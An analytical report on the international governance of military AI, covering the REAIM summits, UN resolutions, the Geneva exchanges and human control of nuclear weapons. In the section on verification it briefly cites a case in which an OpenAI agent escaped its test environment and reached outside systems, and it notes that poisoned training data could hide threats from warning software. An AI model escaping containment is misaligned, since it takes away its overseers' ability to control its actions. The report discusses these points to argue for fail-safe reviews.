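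Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

By Bessent's account, the agreement is much wider than the Seoul clause because it covers every military decision made with AI, including nuclear ones. But it requires only human involvement, not human control. The lack of a text is a larger problem, because American and Chinese officials could honestly remember different commitments from the 2026 talks, whereas any government could quote what the two presidents had affirmed in Lima.

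On 4 December, at their first review conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned about AI in "command, control, communication and early warning systems", according to an Associated Press report published by WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Resolution 80/23 does not name early warning, though many experts count it as part of nuclear command and control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

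### What outsiders could verify

Explaining its votes in the First Committee, India called national moratoriums on producing material for nuclear weapons "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", arguing that a treaty could provide inspections. The same description fits every government's statement on AI and nuclear weapons since 2024, and inspections would be harder to arrange for software than for uranium or plutonium.

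Outsiders can check whether a nuclear-armed state has published a policy on human control, which steps it covers, and whether a new leader keeps it. This public record would grow if states did what paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23 asks, although the General Assembly made reports to other forums voluntary and allowed for national security.

Whether states keep the pledge in practice is much harder to check. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images cannot show which program labelled a radar signal as an attack, or how long an officer spent examining the signal. Even inspectors inside a command centre could have trouble, because a state could show them one version of its software and install another after they left. The state would also have a good reason to refuse access to the code, since a rival who understood it might learn how to deceive the system. RSIS notes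 that nuclear-armed states have consistently been reluctant to disclose any details of these systems, which they design to be isolated and opaque.

A government may not fully understand its own system either. RSIS points out that developers have little data to train AI for nuclear command and control, and few benchmarks for judging its accuracy. Good results in simulations might not carry over to a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the software failed to detect a particular kind of threat, and perhaps nobody would notice until that threat appeared. A state could therefore declare in good faith that people were in control, even though those people relied on a warning system with a hidden fault.

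For this reason, the Rome Declaration calls on nuclear-armed states to conduct "fail-safe reviews" to find ways someone could manipulate or take over their nuclear forces. Gryazin would have the reviewers test whether data or outputs could be corrupted, whether it is clear who is responsible for what, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. States would repeat the reviews as the technology changed. He cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. In his view, the case shows that promises about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that such a model could break into nuclear command systems. Other countries could learn that a review had taken place but would probably have to take its results on trust.

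Gryazin also proposes confidence-building measures that do not require states to reveal sensitive nuclear systems. States could exchange their national principles on human control, announce exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agree on how to contact each other about AI-related incidents. These measures are modelled on the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the Cold War under which European and other states share military information and give notice of major activities.

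Other governments could check some of these measures directly. If a state announced the date of an exercise, its neighbours could compare the announcement with satellite images, and both sides could test a hotline by calling it. These checks would give officials who saw a strange signal a way to ask about it before they acted, but would not prove that a person has to approve a nuclear launch.

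## What did the next summit and the United Nations do with the Blueprint?

At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, governments turned several of the Blueprint's principles into procedures that a defence ministry could adopt. However, fewer states endorsed the new text, and the United States did not endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where 167 states voted for their resolution in 2025 and 171 in 2026. The UN process has much wider support, but so far it has led only to a report and talks.

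### From principles to procedures

In Seoul, governments committed only to discussing measures such as testing and oversight. REAIM's Pathways to Action describes many of those measures in enough detail for an official to start work on them. The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs.

| Subject | Blueprint | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Introduction only | Consider assessing legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the results (14) |
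| Testing | Discuss test protocols (10) | Put test requirements into doctrine and procurement (15) |
| Legal review | Develop review procedures (11) | Conduct reviews (16) |
| Records | Personnel should be able to trace outputs (9(f)) | Keep audit trails and set up incident reporting (18) |
| Responsibility | Humans remain responsible (9(c)) | Set clear chains of command and consider after-action reviews and digital forensics (20) |
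| National organisation | Strategies, standards and legislation (8) | Designate a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer (21) |
| Confidence-building | Encouraged, without examples (11) | Exchange information on policies, hold joint exercises and visits, consider crisis communication (23) |

In the example of the brigade whose software lists 20 buildings an hour, the army would, under the new text, consider the risks before using the software and write test requirements into the supplier's contract. If a strike then hit a school, investigators could use the audit trail to find out which data put the building on the list and who approved the attack. The new text's paragraphs on incident reporting and after-action reviews address an omission in the Blueprint, which has no provision for investigating mistaken attacks.

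Paragraph 15 also links each system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". This helps when an army puts software to a new use. An army that had bought a language model to summarise maintenance reports, for example, could not let intelligence staff use it to pick targets without first testing and validating it for that purpose. The paragraph does not define how narrow a use case should be, so an army could treat two cities as one use case even if people in the second live and travel quite differently.

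Governments also brought back a warning from the 2023 Call to Action, dropped in Seoul, that human overseers have limited time and capacity. Paragraph 12 of the new text lists training and fatigue among the factors that determine how much human involvement is appropriate. A ministry could cite it when deciding how many hours an officer may spend checking targets.

The wording is still soft in places. Governments agreed to "consider" risk assessments and to "encourage" the appointment of a focal point. The instruction to conduct legal reviews is more direct, but it applies only in line with a state's existing obligations, so it adds no duty for a state outside Additional Protocol I. The text contains no error rates or deadlines. States, companies, universities and other organisations are all invited to carry out its recommendations. Britain had already met the recommendation on focal points,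 since 17 of its defence organisations have a senior officer for responsible AI.

Paragraph 11, which has no counterpart in the Blueprint, said that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking that it is reliable and secure. It mentioned artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and artificial superintelligence, which would far surpass people. The problem can arise without either. If an army spends a year testing a system and the supplier releases two stronger versions in the meantime, the results may apply to a version the army no longer uses. Governments recommended only "anticipating" such advances and did not suggest, for example, that an army should wait until its testers had caught up.

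By RSIS's count, governments took up two of the Global Commission's five core recommendations, on grounding military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. They left out a treaty on nuclear decisions, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for new bodies. Paragraph 24 does support regional centres of excellence and directories of contacts, which could do part of the network's work.

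### Who endorsed the new text

By the close of the summit, 35 of the 85 attending states, or about two in five, had endorsed Pathways to Action, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. RSIS counted 40 endorsers on 26 February, and the list on the Spanish foreign ministry's website had grown to 45 by July, still 16 fewer than the 61 states that endorsed the Blueprint. The late additions suggest that some governments needed more time for internal approval.

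Of the 15 known endorsers of the Blueprint, only the United States and Brunei are missing from the Spanish list. At least 14 other endorsers must be missing too, because the total fell by 16. The Dutch list from 2023 gives some idea of who they might be. Twenty-four of the 57 states that endorsed the Call to Action are not on the Spanish list, including China, Poland, the three Baltic states, Rwanda and Zimbabwe. Eight states from the Middle East and North Africa supported the Call to Action, but only Morocco supported the A Coruña text.

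Twelve states on the Spanish list had not endorsed the Call to Action. Four of them, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine, had joined in Seoul. The other eight are Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Panama and Senegal. Some governments that wanted stricter rules still endorsed a voluntary text. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama were among the seven states that proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons in November 2026.

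Pathways to Action is the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China endorsed. RSIS thinks the summit series is still relevant, since two middle powers started it and could keep it going.

### Why support fell

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the possible annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies as sources of that tension. The tension cannot have deterred most allies, because 24 of NATO's 32 members are on the Spanish list, including Denmark, to which Greenland belongs. It may have mattered more to Poland and the Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection. But those countries also border Russia or its ally Belarus, and may instead have been reluctant to accept limits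 that Russia had not. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described this as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear falling behind their adversaries.

A change of policy is the most convincing explanation for the United States' own decision in A Coruña. In 2024, under President Biden, the country endorsed the Blueprint and voted for the first General Assembly resolution on military AI. In late 2025, under President Trump, it voted against the second, only a few months before the decision in A Coruña. Its delegation said the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of AI, the Arms Control Association reported.

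Just Security reported in a July 2026 analysis that the administration has also suspended work on the Political Declaration, which had gained considerable traction among like-minded states. The suspension does not cancel existing endorsements, but the endorsing states' planned working groups have lost the government that was leading them. REAIM has also lost a parallel effort with a more specific text. Just Security notes that Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI, so a later return is possible.

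Delay probably contributed less to the low number of endorsements. The organisers had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, and RSIS believes that governments lost momentum while they waited. A loss of momentum might explain a low turnout, but 85 states came and most of them declined to endorse the text.

Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Her explanation fits the text, because a parliament could check whether its army keeps audit trails more easily than whether it is "human-centric". However, more detail does not always reduce support. The Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action and had a net gain of four endorsements.

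Some observers blamed the new discussions at the UN. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the summits, also sponsored the UN resolutions and meant the resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. That shows the sponsors did not intend the two to compete, but other governments could still choose between them. In the 2025 regional consultations, states with few staff said they wanted to put the UN first. Such a state could vote for a UN resolution in December and see little reason to get three ministries to approve another text in February.

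### The General Assembly resolutions

The Assembly adopted the first Dutch and South Korean resolution, 79/239, in December 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others, and the national replies appeared in the 2025 report, A/80/78.

The summits' clearest influence on the UN resolutions is in their subject. For years, UN talks had dealt mainly with autonomous weapons, but the resolutions cover "artificial intelligence in the military domain", the phrase in REAIM's name, which also includes decision-support systems, intelligence work and logistics. Some of the wording is similar too. The second resolution, 80/58, names the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, as paragraph 7 of the Blueprint does. It also refers to "legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives", and the Blueprint's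 introduction classifies risks in much the same way. However, these expressions are common in UN documents, so the overlap does not prove that diplomats copied them from the Blueprint.

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had opposed it in committee. China voted in favour. The main new provision was a three-day meeting in Geneva, after which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) would give the First Committee a written factual summary.

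Cheyenne Ong, a senior analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describes the negotiations over this step in *The UN’s (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Several delegations asked what kind of meeting they were agreeing to. Someone suggested a series of webinars, which few liked, and the sponsors eventually chose the word "exchanges" because it was broad enough for most delegations. Some wanted an assurance that the meeting would not prejudge their later positions, and one wanted it to have no official status. The sponsors' supporters pointed out how modest the request was, but Russia and the United States voted no. Ong finds it ironic that these "informal exchanges" were the most formal UN process on governing military AI so far.

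### Three days in Geneva

The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and was open to all UN members and observers, international organisations, academics, civil society and companies. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that experts described systems already in use, such as the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and increase the risk of escalation and civilian deaths.

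Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. States agreed on none of them, though most thought further talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to work out what the General Assembly should do next.

Participants from two civil society organisations were disappointed by how the time was spent. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta write in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that only one hour of the three days went to existing and emerging proposals for rules. Most legal discussion concerned humanitarian law. Delegations mentioned human rights law but rarely applied it, for instance to the collection of the personal data that military systems use. If an army registers the fingerprints of a town's residents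 and later uses them to build a target list, the right to privacy applies from the moment of registration. Most of the big technology companies that supply armed forces did not take an active part.

The United States stayed away. Just Security links its absence to the American argument that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty. Earlier in 2026, the United States had also opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members draw up recommendations by consensus. Because of the dispute, the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

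Russia attended and submitted a working paper. Its delegation called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. Russia has its own grievance, since REAIM's hosts never invited it, but some states in the 2025 consultations had also seen REAIM as a Western project. Klare reports that Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Russia accepted the idea of a UN dialogue, provided that it worked by consensus and included all the major powers, and proposed holding it in the Disarmament Commission. Just Security considers the proposal perhaps mischievous, because American objections had just kept the commission from meeting formally.

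China supported a new UN process and criticised the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies. Its support is consistent with its preference for the UN in 2024, and has few drawbacks for China while the process has no power to restrict weapons. Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would soon limit its military advantages.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
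| Blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | Against | For | Against |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| Geneva exchanges, 2026 | Absent | Attended | Attended |
| A new UN process | Rejects a UN role in governing AI | Supports it | Accepts it on conditions |

Most states in Geneva wanted a permanent process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Several said its mandate would need careful thought and that it should focus on specific topics such as confidence-building measures.

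### What states decided in autumn 2026

The sponsors then had a timing problem, because the First Committee would vote in October, but the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would not decide the future of their expert group on autonomous weapons until November. A working group created in October might duplicate the expert group, but if the sponsors waited, they might lose another year.

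The committee approved a third Dutch and South Korean resolution on 30 October, with 171 states in favour. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, written for the South Korean government's website, that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The term suggests something firmer than an informal exchange but less than the working group that many states had wanted, and the uncertainty about November may be one reason. Nguyen also calls the resolution the only one of its kind, which is true only if resolution 80/23 on nuclear command and the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are treated as covering separate subjects. That autumn, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

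The committee's approval recommends the resolution to the full Assembly, which usually votes on such texts in December. With the support of 171 states, the resolution should pass easily. Xinhua reporters Wan and Cao (2026) reported in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* that the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology in international security on 4 December, Beijing time. China's foreign ministry presented it as a response to the technology gap between rich and poor countries and to the abuse of export controls. The caveat about fair access to civilian AI in paragraph 6 of the Blueprint touches on the same dispute.

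The conference on conventional weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand had joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama in proposing negotiations on autonomous weapons. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding agreement in 2026.

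Because autonomous weapons now have a forum for two more years, the structured dialogue can concentrate on the other military uses of AI that the Blueprint covers, especially the decision-support systems that the expert group's mandate largely leaves out.

### Plans for Nairobi

When the A Coruña summit ended, nobody had announced another. In June 2026, Kenya announced at a UNIDIR conference in Geneva, held just after the exchanges, that it would host the next one. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that the country's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, spoke on behalf of Defence Minister Tuya. It will be the first REAIM summit in Africa, and the Kenyan government has scheduled it for 14 and 15 April 2027.

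Thigo said that the Nairobi summit would focus on putting responsible AI into practice through capacity-building, "institutional readiness" and international cooperation. RSIS had recommended much the same in February, arguing that another outcome document would add little after the first three. Kenya continued preparations in the autumn by holding a side event at the UN in New York with South Korea and the Netherlands, which its Ministry of Defence describes in *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*. Neither Thigo's announcement nor the ministry's mentions a new text for endorsement.

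Choosing Kenya as host should help address two earlier complaints, that REAIM was a Western project and that it did too little for countries without advanced AI. Kenya could start by arranging for suppliers to show African procurement officials how to test a system before buying it.

### One universal forum, or summits that companies attend

Supporters of a single UN forum point first to the number of meetings. A foreign ministry that follows military AI may now have to cover the expert group, the First Committee, the structured dialogue and REAIM. Just Security warns that overlapping talks scatter effort and exhaust delegations, which already have working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons to attend. It favours an open-ended working group as a "center of gravity". In such a group, no host would choose who attends, and governments could take part in the drafting,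 whereas before Seoul some had to hope for an early copy of the text.

Such a group would have to decide whether to work by consensus or by majority vote. Consensus would let the United States and Russia block anything they disliked, which might persuade them to take part, but the November conference showed how much a consensus rule can weaken a text. Under majority voting, states could adopt stronger recommendations, though probably without the countries whose armed forces use AI most. The current US administration would be unlikely to join in either case, but Just Security argues that a forum is universal if every state can join, even if some choose not to.

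The best argument for the summits is that they include companies, which build most of the technology. If a ministry wants its targeting software to show an officer why a building is on the target list, the supplier's engineers know whether the software can do that and what it would cost. In A Coruña, governments called REAIM's mix of participants its "distinct added value" and asked industry to work on interfaces and on how people and machines interact. Little of this could have happened at the Geneva exchanges, where few large suppliers spoke.

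Ong makes a related case for defence conferences, because the people who buy and use military AI attend them. The UN treats the subject as disarmament, a field that has traditionally sought restrictions, which will not appeal to a ministry trying to adopt AI quickly. Ong suggests that like-minded defence ministries begin with small projects, and cites the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore. Countries there launched an initiative in 2026 on guiding principles for protecting underwater infrastructure, a year after first discussing the problem. The drawback of this approach is that the countries most likely to misread each other in a crisis are rarely like-minded.

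Companies can also attend these meetings without anyone holding them to account. Joris and colleagues want states to discuss their own duty to regulate suppliers, for example by putting human rights requirements into contracts. A summit that doubles as a trade exhibition, as the one in Seoul did, is not an obvious place for that discussion. States could have held it at the UN meeting but made little attempt to.

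On balance, the UN is the better place to agree on rules, because states are more likely to accept rules they had a chance to shape. The summits are better suited to working out procedures with the people who will have to use them, and REAIM's participants now describe the summits' role this way. But attending both is hardest for the smallest delegations. If a summit produced a model contract clause or a test protocol, those delegations would have a concrete result to bring back, and the UN dialogue would have something specific to discuss.
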